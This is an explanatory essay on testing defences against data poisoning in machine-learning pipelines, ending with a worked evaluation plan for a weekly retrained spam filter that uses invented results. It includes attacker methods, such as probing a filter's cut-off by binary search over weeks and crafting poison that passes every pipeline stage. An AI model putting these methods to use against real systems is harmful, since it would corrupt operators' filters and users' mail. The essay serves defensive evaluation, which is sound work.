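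Some filter changes are also harmless. Suppose all the honest values are within 3 units of zero and a fixed filter accepts values up to 4 units from zero, so five poisoned values can shift the mean by at most 0.19. If the operator tightens the cut-off to 3, that limit still holds, because the filter keeps every honest value and accepts no poisoned value it would have rejected before. Loosening the cut-off would require a new calculation. An operator who expects to adjust the filter often could analyse the loosest version they might use, provided that the stricter versions don't remove clean data.

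Checking components separately can miss problems in the connections between them. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they report that vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models, and that making each model more accurate did not fix them. In some cases, one model failed to stop an invalid input, so later models received data they were never meant to handle. These were attacks on finished systems, but a training pipeline can fail in a similar way if a labelling program passes its mistakes to a filter that treats the labels as correct.

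Results from one system often don't transfer to another. The same attack methods did much more damage to spam and film-review classifiers than to classifiers of handwritten digits, and a stronger penalty on large weights helped in some experiments and hurt in others. But results for the learner alone have the same problem. The tests on Enron data measured the penalty's effect with a filter in place, so someone who knew only how the learner behaved without a filter could have chosen the wrong penalty strength.

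Attacks sometimes work well against defences they weren't designed to beat. The attacks in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* got past many such defences. An operator could use an attack like this as a low-effort first test, although an attack designed for the particular defence might do more damage.

### How much should the attacker know?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. Under this rule, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except a secret key, which is easy to replace if it leaks.

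For a poisoning defence, this means assuming that the attacker knows the learner, the filter and the preprocessing. Cinà and colleagues likewise write that hiding how a defence works should be only an additional protection. Deciding what could serve as the key is harder. A filter's cut-off makes a poor key if attackers can test it. Suppose an attacker knows that the cut-off is between 2 and 4, and can tell each week whether a test message got through. By testing the midpoint of the remaining range each week, the attacker can narrow the cut-off to a range about 0.06 wide in five weeks. The random cut-off that Ou and Samavi recommend is a better secret, if the operator draws a new one before each retraining. The operator can publish the probabilities and keep only the latest draw private.

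Critics reply that real attackers know far less and rarely need sophisticated methods. Apruzzese and colleagues found no real incident in the AI Incident Database that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector had been unsure about in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks known for decades. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues similarly that outsiders can't see the gradients of network intrusion detectors, and that the features constrain each other too much for an attacker to change them freely.

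This evidence is mostly about evasion, and a lack of known incidents is weak evidence about attacks designed to go unnoticed. But the evidence does show that an analysis restricted to mathematically optimal attacks would miss common ones. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend considering what an attack requires, including people's time. In a 2021 competition to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Counting queries alone makes the winner's attack look easier, although it may have taken more work.

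In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what outsiders could access. About 72% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. Closed datasets can still contain public material. Among those who kept their training data closed, 47% used no data from public sources, but 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources.

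The survey also suggests that many experiments poison too much of the training data. Of 16 earlier poisoning papers, 13 altered 10–30% of the training data and the other three altered even more. Fewer than 11% of the practitioners got 10–30% of their data from public sources, and most of the rest got either less or much more. The comparison is limited because a company that takes 80% of its data from the web could also have 20% of its data poisoned. But a single attacker is unlikely to control all the data that a company takes from public sources. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume the attacker can do too much.

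Kerckhoffs's principle and this criticism are compatible, because the principle is about what attackers know, not what they can change. An analyst can assume that an attacker has read the filter's source code without assuming that the attacker wrote 30% of the mail. For a security claim, it makes sense to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the design and realistic access to the data. Tests with less knowledgeable attackers are still worth running, since those attackers are more common, but the results should be reported separately.

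NIST's guidance, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), allows for both kinds of test. It describes attacks with full knowledge of the system as a way to test it against worst-case adversaries and evaluate possible defences, and attacks with minimal knowledge as the most practical. It also counts the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deployment, and the surrounding software as parts of an AI system.

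NIST's list of attacker capabilities is less detailed about the pipeline. It has six entries: control of training data, control of the model, control of test data, limits on changing labels, control of source code and the ability to query the model. It has no separate entry for influence over a filter or a scaling rule. An attacker who shifts a filter's threshold with poisoned messages would count as controlling training data, as would one who only adds points to a fixed pipeline. An analyst who uses the list still has to work out what the poisoned data can change at each stage. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that most defences rest on experiments rather than proofs, so new attacks may defeat them.

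### An evaluation plan for the spam filter

Suppose an operator retrains a spam filter every week on 10,000 new messages and has 2,000 older messages that staff have checked. The operator wants to claim that the error on genuine mail will stay below 6% even if an attacker sends 100 messages a week and controls 50 user accounts. The operator states the attacker's budget in messages and accounts because the attacker has to pay for them.

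The operator starts by listing the components and what an attacker could influence in each.

| Component | What the attacker could influence | Test of this component alone |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The text and number of messages | How many planted messages reach the training data? |
| Labelling | Reports from the attacker's accounts | How many false reports does it take to change a label? |
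| Feature extraction | Word frequencies, and so the choice of words | How much does the list of words change? |
| Outlier filter | Which messages pass, and the thresholds if they depend on new mail | What share of poisoned and genuine messages does it remove? |
| Training | The score of each word | What is the error if all the poison gets through? |
| Score cut-offs | Their position, if they depend on new mail | How far do they move? |
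| Launch test | The test messages, if they come from user reports | Does the test reject a model that is known to be poisoned? |

The operator then defines three attackers: an outsider who can only send messages, an account holder who can only report them, and one who can do both. All three know all the code and settings, but they don't have the 2,000 checked messages. They get other messages from the same period instead, since a real attacker could probably collect something similar. The operator repeats the tests with attackers who know only how spam filters generally work, and compares the results to see how much the defence depends on secrecy.

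Tests of single components help to locate problems, but supporting the claim requires tests of the whole pipeline. For each candidate attack, the operator plants the messages and false reports, runs every step as usual, retrains the model and measures its error. The operator starts with simple attacks, such as messages full of dictionary words and false reports on ordinary mail, then searches for the most damaging messages that can pass all the steps. Each combination of defences needs a newly designed attack, because an attack designed for one combination may fail against another for trivial reasons. If a redesigned attack does less damage than a simple one, the search isn't working properly and its result is weak evidence about the defence.

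The messages should stay in date order. If the operator shuffles them, every new spam campaign will appear in both the checked messages and the new ones, and the filter will seem better at recognising genuine mail than it is. Running the test over several consecutive weeks also shows whether small amounts of poison build up.

To assess the filter's drawbacks on clean data, the operator measures the error without any attack, the share of genuine messages that the filter discards, and the same share for messages from new campaigns, which an outlier filter is especially likely to remove.

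The table below shows invented results for two defences. One is an outlier filter fitted to the checked messages, and the other limits how much each account's reports count. The last row is for a model trained only on the checked messages.

| Defence | Error without attack | Attack designed for the learner alone | False reports | Attack redesigned for this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 24% | 15% | 24% |
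| Outlier filter | 3.4% | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| Report limits | 3.1% | 23% | 5% | 23% |
| Both | 3.5% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Checked messages only | 5.0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The outlier filter alone can't support the claim. It cuts the error from the attack on the learner from 24% to 4%, but the redesigned attack still reaches 16%. The operator also needs to test the defences together. Separately, the filter lowers the highest error by 8 percentage points and the report limits lower it by 1, but together they lower it by 13, because each blocks a route that the attacker could otherwise use to avoid the other.

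Even with both defences, the error can reach 11%, so the claim of 6% fails. Training on the checked messages alone keeps the error within 6%, but gives a higher error than the two defences in ordinary weeks. If the redesigned attack happened in a share p of weeks, the two defences would give an average error of (3.5 + 7.5p)%. Training on the checked messages alone would give 5%, so the two defences would have the lower average error only if such attacks came in fewer than one week in five. An operator who can't tolerate a single week at 11% should use the checked messages alone, however rare the attacks are.

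The 11% is also only the highest error the operator's search found. A certified bound could add an upper limit if the learner is convex, the filter is fixed and the bound's other conditions hold. The true worst case would then lie between 11% and that limit. Without such a bound, the operator can report the strongest attack found and the effort spent searching, but can't rule out a stronger one.

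Ordinary security measures belong in the same plan. Cinà and colleagues recommend controlling who can change training data, monitoring the system and recording who supplied what. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers rarely succeeded on their first attempt, even with full knowledge of a system, so blocking accounts after several suspicious submissions could make an attack much harder. The operator can test these measures by secretly poisoning a copy of the system and timing how long staff take to notice the poisoning, trace the accounts responsible and retrain the model without their messages.
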